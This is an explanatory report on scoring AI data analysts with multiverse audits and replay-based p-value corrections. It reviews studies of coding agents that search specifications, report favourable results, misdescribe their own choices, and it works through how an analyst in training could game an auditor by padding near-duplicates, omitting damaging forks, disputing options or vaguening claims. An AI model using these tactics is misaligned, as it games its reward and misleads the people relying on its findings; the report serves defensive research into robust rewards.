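In the audit's last steps, an agent compares the results with the paper's text. It looks up what the researchers wrote about the choices that most threaten their claim and reruns any check they described. In five of the ten papers, an explicit statement about robustness or a diagnostic check didn't match the data. One paper, for example, states that clustering at the correct level doesn't change the results, but all its main specifications lost significance when the agent clustered at that level.

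The larger finance study found similar problems. The papers contained nothing about 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening. For another 18%, the papers included a testable statement that the agents' rerun didn't support, although errors in the rebuilt data may explain some of these mismatches. The papers included a reason or a check for only 7%.

Conventional robustness checks also tend to give more favorable results than a full multiverse, because they usually change one choice at a time. Among claims whose main estimate the agents had reproduced, the original specification supported the claim in 81% of cases under the auditor's test. Support fell to 64% after one change and 47% after three or more.

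An AI analyst's report could contain the same kinds of statement. A developer could check them separately from the main claim and penalise an analyst for writing that its result "doesn't depend on the outlier rule" when it does. This would be easier than scoring that claim, because the analyst has already named the check to run.

### A second model repeats the audit

Gao and Xiao used two Claude models for the original audits. To see how much the results depended on those models, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole process on all ten papers without seeing the earlier results. They matched the options in the original multiverses with the second model's versions. The two audits gave the same rating to 221 of 334 matched options, or 66%. The audits agreed on 74% of the options for statistical methods, but only 60% of those for what to measure and whom to include. The comparison leaves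 out options that only one audit proposed, so it doesn't capture all the differences.

The two audits reached the same overall verdict on six papers, but their survival rates were often far apart.

| Paper | Original survival rate | Repeat survival rate | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | No, different test |
| B | 9% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 3% | 6% | Yes |
| D, first outcome | 78% | 0% | No, different view of the test |
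| E | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| F, second analysis | 20% | not comparable | Yes |
| G | 17% | 6% | Yes |
| H | 0% | 38% | No, different test |
| I | 10% | 46% | No, missing fork |
| J | 47% | 0% | Yes |

(The repeat covered only Paper F's second analysis and scored it against the wrong direction.)

Papers A, D and J had some of the highest survival rates in the original audit but scored zero in the repeat. Papers H and I, which had originally scored 0% and 10%, scored highest in the repeat. The two audits agreed on six verdicts, which may be acceptable for a report that an expert will read. But a training algorithm would receive only the survival rate, and in this small sample switching models nearly reversed which claims scored well.

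The two audits of Paper J produced different scores, but both concluded that the data didn't support an effect. The original audit based this on the placebo test, which its survival rate didn't include, while the second model's version of the published analysis gave an estimate close to zero.

Paper I's scores differed mainly because the second model never proposed controlling for an existing trend. The groups that adopted the treatment had already been on a different trend, and the gap was about as large as the published effect. The original auditor controlled for this trend in every specification and got a survival rate of 10%, while the second model got 46% without the control. Gao and Xiao report that every omission they observed made the claim look more robust, though leaving out an option that supports the claim would make it look less robust. They recommend combining lists of options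 from several models.

The dispute over Paper H was about the significance test. Paper H reported that a randomly assigned treatment affected two subgroups differently. The original auditor chose randomization inference, which reshuffles the treatment much as Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the hurricane names. Even with no effect in the data, the paper's specification produced about four-fifths of the reported estimate on average, because its estimate included an existing difference between the subgroups. None of the 180 specifications was significant under this test, and the lowest p-value was 0.120.

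The second model chose the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps the actual assignment and randomly changes the unexplained part of the outcome for whole clusters. Under this test, 38% of its 120 specifications supported the claim. The original audit also found the paper's own specification significant with this bootstrap. Gao and Xiao say the two methods answer different questions. For this claim, randomization inference seems more informative because its comparison includes the bias in the published specification.

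Gao and Xiao then gave the vetting step for four papers to a third model, GPT-6 Astra. It agreed with the other two models on Paper B, where the standard advice on clustering determines the choice. For Paper H, it chose the bootstrap and rated randomization inference questionable. For Papers A and D, it approved none of the listed tests for the main result. Paper D had too few treated and untreated units, and the test for Paper A assumed that other calendar dates were interchangeable with the real one. A reward would need a rule for such cases, because a score of zero would treat a claim that nobody can test properly as if it had failed.

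### What a reward based on these scores would inherit

The survival rate depends on statistical power, the chance that an analysis detects a real effect. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* reports more support for claims with larger published t-statistics. Among papers on the same policy or event, the share of supporting specifications was about 20 percentage points higher when the t-statistic was 2.7 times as large. Greater power could explain this, but so could selective reporting, because researchers who search until p falls just below 0.05 end up with small t-statistics. A low survival rate therefore doesn't distinguish an honest analyst with a small sample from one that searched for its result.

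It also gives many claims the same score. In that study, 23% of the claims had no supporting specifications, and a training algorithm can't learn which of two reports is better if both score zero. The study's alternative is the median signed z, the median of the specifications' z-scores after giving a minus sign to each estimate in the wrong direction. Under this measure, Paper G's corrected p-values of 0.051 and 0.098 would count as about 1.95 and 1.65, compared with 1.96 for p = 0.05. Power would still affect the score, but a near miss would no longer count the same as a result in the opposite direction.

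Near-copies can still inflate the survival rate, because Gao and Xiao removed only exact duplicates, and only in some of their calculations. If Paper J's auditor had listed a near-copy of the original comparison, that would have added 96 specifications, about 90 of which would have survived. The survival rate would have risen from 47% to 63% (181/288) without any new evidence.

The reward would also depend on the auditor's rulings. The repeat on the ten management papers suggests that a new audit could differ a lot for an individual claim, which is what a reward has to score. Changing some of the rulings had little effect on averages across the finance papers. In 251 of them, the auditor had excluded at least one of the researchers' own options, and restoring those options raised average support only from 23% to 26%. Limiting the multiverse to options rated valid, without the questionable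 ones, also made little difference. But these checks changed only part of one auditor's work, and each finance paper was audited only once, so it's unclear how much a new audit of those papers would differ.

Gao and Xiao warn against treating their findings as "automated verdicts". A claim that depends on a defensible choice isn't necessarily wrong, and the agents can make mistakes, so Gao and Xiao want researchers to be able to inspect and challenge an audit. They also don't know how often the method raises a false alarm. To find out, they would need to test it on findings known to be robust, null results and analyses with deliberate flaws.

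If audits were used as a training reward, scoring would be automated and no researcher would be there to challenge each score. A developer could limit the damage from wrong scores by running several auditors and withholding the reward when they disagree about the test or the list of forks. Papers A, D, H and I would fail that check, but Paper B's clustering would pass because all three models ruled the same way on it.

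## How an analyst could raise its score by shaping the alternatives

The auditors of the ten management papers disagreed about which options to list and which to allow, even though they had no stake in the survival rate. An analyst in training would gain from a high survival rate. If it could influence the list, for example because the auditor took the forks from the analyst's own report, it could learn to shape the list instead of making more robust claims. There is no training run to study, so the evidence comes from agents that researchers steered with instructions.

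### What instructions do to an analyst's conclusions

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents analysed data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. The researchers varied how they framed the task and how hard they pushed for a significant result. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, report that the agents' estimates stayed stable both under ordinary requests and when the researchers asked outright for significant results, which the agents refused to produce, saying this would be scientific misconduct.

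The agents complied when a prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. They searched systematically through specifications, and their results became more inflated when the research design left them more choices. This is a problem for multiverse audits, because an auditor uses much the same language when it asks an analyst to explore the range of defensible results.

Bertran and colleagues examined whether screening can undo this steering. They gave each agent one of three datasets, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand. The hypotheses concerned red cards in football, the time programmers take with and without AI assistance, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. Four language models each worked under five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible.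 The other two told the agent to search for the specification that best supported the hypothesis, and the more forceful of them also told it not to mention the search in its report.

The search instructions also required the agent to provide a short set of robustness checks that would reinforce the main conclusion, and to avoid adding adverse alternatives that it could call inferior or poorly justified. The agent therefore had to shape the alternatives as well as the headline result.

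A separate auditor agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong estimand or unsound inference. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under each of the three milder sets of instructions, compared with 53% and 57% under the two that called for a search.

The share of runs in which the AI analyst declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most forceful instructions than under the sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Screening narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and the conclusions that passed screening still varied with the underlying model.

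One reason may be that the auditor judged each run separately, and a sound analysis can still be the most favourable of many. Gunsilius and colleagues report a similar problem in another set of agent analyses, where AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of them sound even though the p-values bunched just below 0.05.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that an agent's conclusions can reverse even when its estimates barely change. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under each set of instructions, using the same immigration question as the persona experiment behind the m-value. Giving the agents an anti-immigration belief changed some of their methods but not their average estimates. Beliefs did affect the findings in the persona experiment, but each agent in that experiment picked one statistical model out of 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues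 averaged over every model an agent ran. The two experiments also used different AI models.

The agents also received a prompt to explore other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 with the ordinary prompt. The share of its estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Codex declared the hypothesis supported in 5 of 20 runs, up from 3.

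An auditor that only recomputed Claude Code's estimates would have found little wrong. To catch the reversal, it would also have to check that the analyst's written conclusion matches the claim it scored.

### The arithmetic of padding and exclusion

An invented example shows how much an analyst could gain by changing the list of specifications. An auditor runs 24 specifications of a claim, half with outlier rule A and half with outlier rule B. Nine of the 12 specifications under A support the claim, compared with one of the 12 under B, so the survival rate is 10/24, or 42%.

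The analyst could pad the set with near-duplicates. If rule A drops observations more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, the analyst could also propose cut-offs of 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. Suppose all four cut-offs give the same 12 results. Then 36 of the 48 specifications that use them support the claim, and the survival rate for the whole set is 37/60, or 62%.

The analyst could instead persuade the auditor that rule B is invalid. Only the 12 specifications under A would remain, and the survival rate would be 9/12, or 75%. Keeping B off the list from the start has the same effect. If the analyst adds enough variants, padding can bring the score close to 75%, but never to exactly 75%.

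The auditor can cancel out the padding by giving each rule half of the total weight, however many variants it has:

A(c) = ½ × 36/48 + ½ × 1/12 = 0.375 + 0.042 = 0.417

This restores the original 42%. It does nothing about exclusion, because A is then the only rule left and receives all the weight.

| Specifications in the set | Number that support the claim | Score with equal weight per specification | Score with equal weight per rule |
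|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 of 24 | 42% | 42% |
| Four variants of A, and B | 37 of 60 | 62% | 42% |
| A only | 9 of 12 | 75% | 75% |

Weighting by fork works only if the auditor can recognise near-duplicates. The last column applies only if the auditor recognises the four variants as a single rule. If it treated them as four separate options alongside B, each of the five would get a fifth of the weight, and the score would be 62% again.

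### Recognising near-duplicates

Duplicates appear even when nobody is trying to inflate a score. In the runs that Alizadeh and colleagues examined, 35% of Claude Code's models and 26% of Codex's were identical to at least one other model from the same agent. The figure for human teams was 32%, but their largest group of identical models contained only 3, compared with 18 for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. The agents' groups were larger mainly because the agents kept repeating robustness checks on one preferred specification. If each model had one vote, that specification could get up to 18 votes.

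Alizadeh and colleagues gave every run the same total weight when they compared the groups. One run produced 107 models and others produced only two, so weighting by run keeps a prolific agent from dominating a pooled set. It doesn't help with duplicates within a single analyst's proposed list.

*ForkSCOPE*, which maps forks across many analyses, takes a more direct approach by merging two actions if swapping one for the other would not change what the analysis did. Its developers checked this by labelling pairs without seeing the system's answers. Two human raters agreed 82% of the time, and two independent runs of the system agreed 85% of the time. For all 19 pairs that both runs judged to be the same, the majority of the raters agreed.

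That check used duplicates that arose by accident. An analyst could add near-duplicates deliberately, such as a cut-off of 3.01 standard deviations alongside one of 3. The change might keep one extra person in the sample, so it is technically a different analysis. *ForkSCOPE* also keeps options separate when it is unclear whether they are the same, because a wrong merge would hide a real disagreement. This is sensible for mapping analysts' choices, but in a reward it would favour an analyst that pads its list.

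An auditor that scores claims would have to merge specifications more readily. It could rerun them on resampled data and look for pairs whose estimates rise and fall together. It should merge a pair only if both the code and the results are similar, since agreement between two different methods is the evidence the audit is meant to find. The joint test also limits the gain from padding. No one seems to have tried any of these measures on an analyst deliberately adding duplicates.

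### Leaving out a damaging fork

Omitting a damaging alternative can affect the score more than padding the set with harmless ones. In the audits of Paper I, one missing control accounted for most of the gap between survival rates of 10% and 46%. An analyst could encourage such omissions by writing a report that gives the auditor no reason to think of the damaging alternative.

*ForkSCOPE* shows how much a report can leave out. It covers 204 of the red-card analyses that Bertran and colleagues collected, including those from agents told to search for support, and 19 analyses by human teams. The developers extracted the decisions from the code, then checked how many they could recover from the written reports alone. They recovered about 64% for the AI agents and 53% for the human teams. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions had no matching statement in the report, and the others they missed were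 presumably described too vaguely to identify.

An auditor that takes its forks from the report would therefore miss at least a third of the decisions. Reading the code recovers the ones in the final script at moderate cost. Extracting decisions cost $1.91 per analysis, and the complete map of 223 analyses cost $804. But the reading isn't fully reliable. In one comparison, the share of unreported decisions roughly doubled when the developers switched from a Claude Opus model to a Claude Sonnet model, and they don't yet know which result is more accurate.

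The final script also doesn't show what the analyst tried and deleted, such as an outcome it abandoned after a disappointing result. The auditor needs a log of the whole session to find these deleted attempts. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor full transcripts, and a developer training its own analyst could do the same.

Code and logs show which options the analyst took, but the auditor still has to find the alternatives. A list drawn up in advance may be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* recovered at least 91% of the 11 decision points in Bertran and colleagues' curated codebook for the red-card data, but 60% of the most common decision points in the analyses were missing from the codebook.

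Gao and Xiao recommend pooling the options that several AI models propose. A fork would then be missing only if every model overlooked it or the analyst influenced them all. Forks may still go missing fairly often, because models from different developers tend to make similar choices. Alizadeh and colleagues compared analyses using an index that runs from 0 for no shared choices to 1 for identical ones. The median similarity between a Claude Code analysis and a Codex analysis was 0.55. The median similarity to the human teams' analyses was 0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex.

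The agents also tended to leave out the same countries. Only two of the 20 Claude Code runs and one of the 20 Codex runs included Eastern Europe, compared with five of the 20 human teams. The choice of countries was an important source of disagreement among the human teams, so adding options from human analyses might reveal more omissions than adding another model. No one has tested how often a pooled list reveals a fork that an analyst has deliberately left out.

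The auditor can also set the list before anyone has seen a result. Linde and colleagues advise human researchers to preregister the most important combinations of choices, because selecting them gives researchers another way to influence the outcome. The auditor should then run the listed analyses itself, since coding agents don't reliably follow their own plans. Alizadeh and colleagues found that every Claude Code run produced more specifications than it had planned, 2.6 times as many on average. Three Codex runs produced only two specifications each, although every Codex plan had included at least 14.

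A fixed list is still vulnerable if the analyst can predict it. An analyst trained against the same auditor for long enough could learn which forks that auditor usually overlooks. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a defence against a related problem, in which researchers who use a language model to label text try different prompts until the labels support their claim. The researcher would commit to a prompt, then repeat the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The evaluation uses two tasks in which the claimed effect doesn't exist, so any apparent support must be false.

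A developer could adapt this idea by having a newly released model list the forks. The analyst would have had no chance to learn that model's habits, but it could still exploit any blind spots the new model shared with the old one. This version is only a suggestion.

### Arguing that an option is invalid

An auditor has to exclude some options, because invalid ones can make a true effect look doubtful, as invalid controls did in the job-training data. So the auditor can't ignore an analyst's objection to rule B, even though the analyst would gain 33 percentage points if the objection succeeded.

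Agents can easily produce objections, as Balani and Panda found in an experiment. They gave a language model summaries of invented study results under four different instructions and collected 480 responses. Another model, given the correct interpretation, judged the responses. When the results showed a clear effect and the model was asked only for weaknesses, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect, citing, for example, the sample size or suspiciously uniform results. With neutral instructions, none of the 30 did so.

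In another summary, an apparent effect had failed a robustness check. None of the 120 responses to that summary reached the wrong conclusion, regardless of the instructions. The evidence is weak because the experiment used only one summary of each kind and relied on an AI judge, but it suggests that an auditor should trust a check it can run more than an argument.

One defence is to require a specific reason for every exclusion and to test that reason where possible. If the analyst objects that rule B lets data-entry errors through, the auditor can look for them. Many reasons are harder to test. Gao and Xiao's two auditing models disagreed on a third of their shared options even though neither had a stake in the result, and a persuasive analyst might influence many such rulings.

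When the dispute can't be settled, the auditor can follow Del Giudice and Gangestad's advice for Type U decisions and give each option its own multiverse. The claim would score 75% under A and 8% under B. If the reward used the lower score, the analyst would gain nothing by merely raising doubts about B. The auditor would still have to remove options that are clearly wrong, since any one of them could give a good claim a low score.

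Selective criticism is harder to prevent. Suppose A and B both have real faults, and the analyst points out only B's. The objection is true and passes every check, but the score still rises to 75%. The auditor could examine every option equally closely, but it might not find A's faults without help.

Keeping the results hidden until the exclusions are final would make it harder for the analyst to choose which options to try to exclude. *ForkSCOPE* similarly shows human reviewers which forks affect the outcome, but not the direction in which each option moves it. But the analyst may not need to see the results. In the immigration audit behind the m-value, a statistical model could usually classify estimates correctly as positive or negative from descriptions of the specifications alone. An analyst with similar knowledge could guess which options to try to exclude, so none of these defences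 fully prevents the problem.

### Changing the question or the claim

The analyst could also remove rule B by redefining the estimand, without calling the rule invalid. If the claim is only about people without extreme values, an analysis that includes everyone estimates a different quantity, and the auditor would have to drop it. Redefining the estimand can be legitimate. In the vitamin D table, for example, the auditor should drop the four unweighted rows if the estimand is the association in the whole US population.

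To prevent this, the developer can fix the estimand in the task before the analyst sees the data. Bertran and colleagues did so, as did one version of the persona experiment. Instructions still affected the findings in both, so this defence blocks only one of the ways an analyst can shape its results. Fixing the estimand also doesn't suit open-ended research, where choosing what to estimate is part of the work.

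An analyst could also raise its score by making the claim vaguer. With the prompt requesting supportive results, five of the 20 Codex runs counted the hypothesis as supported if either the stock or the flow of immigrants had a significant negative estimate. With the ordinary prompt, one run used this either/or rule. If the two tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, the rule would have a false-positive rate of 9.75%.

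Twelve of Claude Code's 20 plans stated no rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis, up from nine with the ordinary prompt. At least 10 of those 12 runs declared support. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code's verdicts changed because it avoided stating rules, not because it relaxed them.

Having a rule didn't seem to help much either. Under the supportive prompt, 18 runs declared support and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have declared support. Under the ordinary prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. One run under the supportive prompt set aside the non-significant result of the test that its main specification called for and used a more lenient count instead.

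The auditor should therefore write and apply the rule. It could require every claim to state a direction, a minimum size, a population and a criterion for support, and then score only that statement. A developer would still have to reward precise claims more than safe ones. Nobody appears to have tested this format as part of a reward.

The format should also let the analyst answer that the data can't settle the question. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes tasks where the correct response is to report that data or code is missing. Prompts that encouraged the agents to confirm a result lowered accuracy on these tasks from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex, even though overall accuracy held steady or improved.

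Balani and Panda found a related problem using a study too small to distinguish a real effect from no effect. When the instructions asked for signs of significance, all 30 responses drew the wrong conclusion. Most said with too much confidence that there was no effect, rather than inventing one. An analyst rewarded for robust null results could learn to make the same mistake.

### Choosing a hypothesis that happens to look robust

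An analyst can also leave the list and the wording alone and search for a hypothesis that does well. Simonsohn (2016) demonstrated this in *P-hacked Hypotheses Are Deceivingly Robust*, using the 2010 wave of the General Social Survey, a large US survey. He explored the data until he found that people with an odd respondent number were about 11 percentage points more likely to read horoscopes than people with an even one (p < 0.01). He then made up a theory that being prompted to think of "oddness" leads people to seek information from less traditional sources.

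The effect can't be real, because the survey assigned the numbers after people could already have read their horoscopes, and the respondents never learned them. Yet the estimate barely changed as Simonsohn added more control variables. By chance, more horoscope readers had received odd numbers, and every specification used the same people with the same numbers. Robustness checks can expose a false result that comes from an unusual specification, but are much less useful when the result comes from a chance pattern in the sample. An audit that varied the controls would therefore give the horoscope claim a high score.

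Such claims are easy to find in a large dataset. If an analyst tests six independent hypotheses and none is true, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 26%. With 45 hypotheses, it is 90%. An analyst that ran the joint test on all 45 and submitted the best one would also have a 90% chance of passing.

Even perfect defences against padding, omission and exclusion might not stop this search. The auditor needs evidence that the analyst didn't use when it chose the hypothesis. Simonsohn recommends a conceptual replication, which tests a different prediction of the same theory and can often use the same dataset. For example, if odd numbers made people prefer less traditional sources, people with odd numbers should also be more likely to read blogs instead of academic articles.

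If the theory is false, the new test must be independent of the original one. Asking whether people consult tarot readers would be a poor choice. If superstitious people had received more of the odd numbers by chance, people with odd numbers would be more likely both to read horoscopes and to consult tarot readers, and the false theory would pass again.

Simonsohn also recommends checking whether an effect is larger where the theory predicts it will be. He once studied how the prices of infant car seats on eBay responded to a safety rating in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. A referee pointed out that the rating should affect the prices of new seats more, because the magazine advises against buying used ones. The data confirmed this, which would have been unlikely if the original finding had been a coincidence.

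An analyst could also search through possible replications and report only those that worked. Simonsohn thinks readers can catch this fairly easily if they know which variables were available. An auditor of AI analysts could instead choose the replication after the analyst has committed to its claim and theory. Choosing one would be harder if the theory is vague enough to fit many results, or if the claim is practical and makes few other predictions. Nobody seems to have tried using this kind of audit as a reward for AI analysts.

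The auditor could instead count the hypotheses in the analyst's log and demand stronger evidence when there are many. But the analyst may have learned before the session what a well-known dataset contains. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled published findings about red cards instead of analysing the data. An agent with such knowledge could pick a hypothesis it expected to look robust, and its log would contain only one test. No audit that reuses the same data can completely prevent this, because a chance pattern in those data can look just as robust as a real effect.

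## Replaying the analyst on resampled data to correct for selection

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to check the analyst's search without listing alternative analyses. They change the data, rerun the analyst and see whether it chooses the same analysis. If it tends to drop that analysis when the result looks weaker, it probably chose the analysis for its result, and the reported p-value is too low.

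### Significant findings in data without effects

To see how often agents select in this way, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants and recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The researchers gave the data to coding agents and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They invited the agents to explore, but also told them to discuss the alternatives and the exploratory nature of the finding.

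| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Median number of tests counted in those reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 |

All of these significant findings were false, and they came from choosing among many tests. The tests themselves were sound. In a companion experiment, Luna's chosen analyses gave significant results in only 4.1% to 5.9% of fresh datasets without effects. Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 tests, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant in about 60% of datasets. Luna reached 98%, so it must also have tried subgroups or different models. The length of the search doesn't explain the differences between agents, since Opus counted the most tests and reported the fewest significant findings.

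Real data gave much the same result. Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the treatment in two published experiments, one on a workplace wellness programme and one on financial information for mothers, and added an invented treatment to a consumer survey. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the 102 resulting datasets.

The researchers applied their correction only to Luna's findings. The share that was significant fell from 98.0% to 5.1% in the simulated trials and from 97.1% to 5.9% in the real data, close to the 5% that a valid test should give.

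### How the replay works

The method relies on two features of coding agents. Someone can reset an agent and run it again, and the agent's chosen analysis exists as a program that will run on other data. The correction has six steps:

1. The analyst works on the full dataset and reports one analysis. It saves a program that runs this analysis and describes its statistical model and null hypothesis in words.
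2. The auditor draws random subsamples of the data, in most of the experiments a tenth of the full size.
3. The auditor runs the saved program on each subsample. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is at or below the one the analyst reported.
4. Fresh copies of the analyst receive favourable and unfavourable subsamples, with the original prompt, and each chooses its own analysis.
5. Each copy then reads the original description and judges whether its own analysis has the same model and null hypothesis.
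6. The auditor compares how often the copies repeated the original choice on favourable and unfavourable subsamples.

Running the saved program takes almost no time, so the auditor can sort many subsamples before replaying the agent on any of them. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the program took to run it.

The copies have to treat each subsample as an ordinary dataset, so the auditor draws rows without replacement. The bootstrap would repeat rows, and an agent might notice the duplicates and change its behaviour. In early runs, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. Gunsilius and colleagues then updated the codebook for each subsample.

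### The corrected p-value

Let u be the reported p-value and p the value that the same analysis gives on a new dataset without an effect. An ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst would have reported this analysis whatever the data looked like. The corrected version counts only the datasets on which the analyst would have chosen it. By Bayes' rule:

P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

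For a valid test, P(p ≤ u) equals u when there is no effect. The remaining fraction is the selection multiplier. Therefore:

corrected p-value = reported p-value × selection multiplier

Suppose an analyst reports p = 0.03. It picks this analysis on 10% of all datasets, but on 24% of those where the analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower. The multiplier is 0.24/0.10 = 2.4, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.4 = 0.072, which is no longer significant.

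Counting datasets gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 datasets without an effect, the analyst would report this analysis on 1,000. The analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower on 300 of the 10,000, and the analyst would report it on 72 of those 300. So when there is no effect and the analyst reports this analysis, the p-value is 0.03 or lower in 72 of 1,000 cases, or 7.2% of the time.

In practice, the auditor replays favourable subsamples far more often than they would occur by chance, so it has to reweight the results. If the copies repeat the choice at rate a₁ on favourable subsamples and a₀ on the others:

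multiplier = a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

An analyst that makes the same choice regardless of the result has a multiplier of 1 and keeps its original p-value. For Luna's findings in the simulated trials, the median multiplier was 19. A reported p-value would then have to be below about 0.0026 to stay under 0.05 after the correction.

Gunsilius and colleagues also simulated a simple selector whose rule they knew, so that they could check the estimates against an exact answer. With 25 replays in each group, the method gave the same verdict as the exact correction in 96% of datasets, and with 1,000 replays it did so in 99.8%.

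Real agents are harder to measure because they often choose something new when replayed. In the simulated trials, Luna repeated its original choice on 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of the 99 findings, none of the 640 replays repeated the original choice, so the multiplier could not be estimated and the finding counted as not significant. The low false-positive rate is therefore partly due to findings that the method could not assess.

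The correction also misses some real effects. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while Luna's finding survived correction in 49%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Luna sometimes chose an outcome that the programme didn't affect, which explains part of the gap.

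### Minimum wages and immigration

Gunsilius and colleagues also tried the method on two published datasets. The first was from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants, which compared New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen from $4.25 to $5.05, with neighbouring Pennsylvania. The agent was prompted to report the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses it could justify. Luna reported that the wage increase had added about 3 full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant. The copies worked on random sets of 150 restaurants.

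The second was the immigration survey, which Luna had analysed for a pro-immigration think tank. Luna found that support for government help for the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher. Here the copies worked on 16 of the 46 countries at a time.

| Data and agent | Reported p | Choice repeated, favourable subsamples | Choice repeated, other subsamples | Multiplier | Corrected p |
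|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |
| Immigration, GPT-6-Luna | 0.012 | 15.8% | 6.4% | 2.42 | 0.030 |

The immigration finding remains significant after the correction, even allowing for the limited number of replays. Luna's minimum-wage finding is borderline, because its corrected p-value has an upper confidence limit of 0.052. Most of the selection in the minimum-wage data came from two decisions: how to measure employment and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. Luna's copies chose a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result.

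Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection on this task. In 97% of its replays, it did not lead with the most statistically compelling result. It named Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions, so it might have been following a study it remembered, but disguising the data raised its multiplier only to 1.01. The same model reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

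An agent's own account of its choices is also unreliable. In the immigration analysis, Luna logged its comparison of outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but it was more than twice as likely to pick the analysis when the result was favourable.

The correction is less well justified for the immigration data than for the simulations, because the theory requires each subsample to be a small fraction of the data and the sampled units to be independent. Each subsample contains 16 of the 46 countries, more than a third, and neighbouring countries may have similar attitudes for shared reasons.

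### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents often adjust for multiple tests without being asked. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. After its minimum-wage analysis, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and used a similar method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while replay raised it only to 0.053.

A Bonferroni correction is valid if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes everything the analyst might have reported. Sol's list met neither condition. On the subsamples, the number of tests it listed ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the copies chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. The copies chose 129 different analyses, but multiplying the p-value of 0.027 by just 38 gives more than 1. Sol's list was too short for a valid correction, yet correcting for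 even that many tests erases the finding. A developer who set the standard of evidence by counting the tests in an analyst's log would have the same problem.

The agents also rarely displayed their corrections prominently. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings somewhere in the report, and Luna corrected 58%. But the agents gave the corrected p-value in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of their significant findings, depending on the agent. They never returned the corrected p-value as their main result.

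Inconsistent corrections can hide real effects too. Gunsilius and colleagues compared 49 simulated trials with a moderate true effect in which Sol had chosen the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and for none in the other nine, and it detected 30 of the 49 effects. A correction based on how Sol selected that analysis in fresh trials, which had no true effect, detected 39.

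### Which assumptions hold during training

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on finished models, not during training. A developer who rewarded low corrected p-values would change the analyst while measuring it and give it an incentive to break some of the method's assumptions. Any claim about how an analyst would respond to that reward is therefore a prediction.

The easiest assumption to meet is that the prompt is fixed, meaning that nobody revises the instructions after seeing results. An automated training task can guarantee this better than a session in which a human user asks follow-up questions.

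The analyst must also stay the same between the report and the replays. Training keeps updating the model, so the developer would have to save the version that wrote each report and replay it. Saving the version doesn't help if the analyst has already trained on the same dataset. It may have learned which analysis gives a good result there, and would then choose that analysis on nearly every subsample. The multiplier would be close to 1, because the selection happened in earlier training sessions that the replay doesn't repeat.

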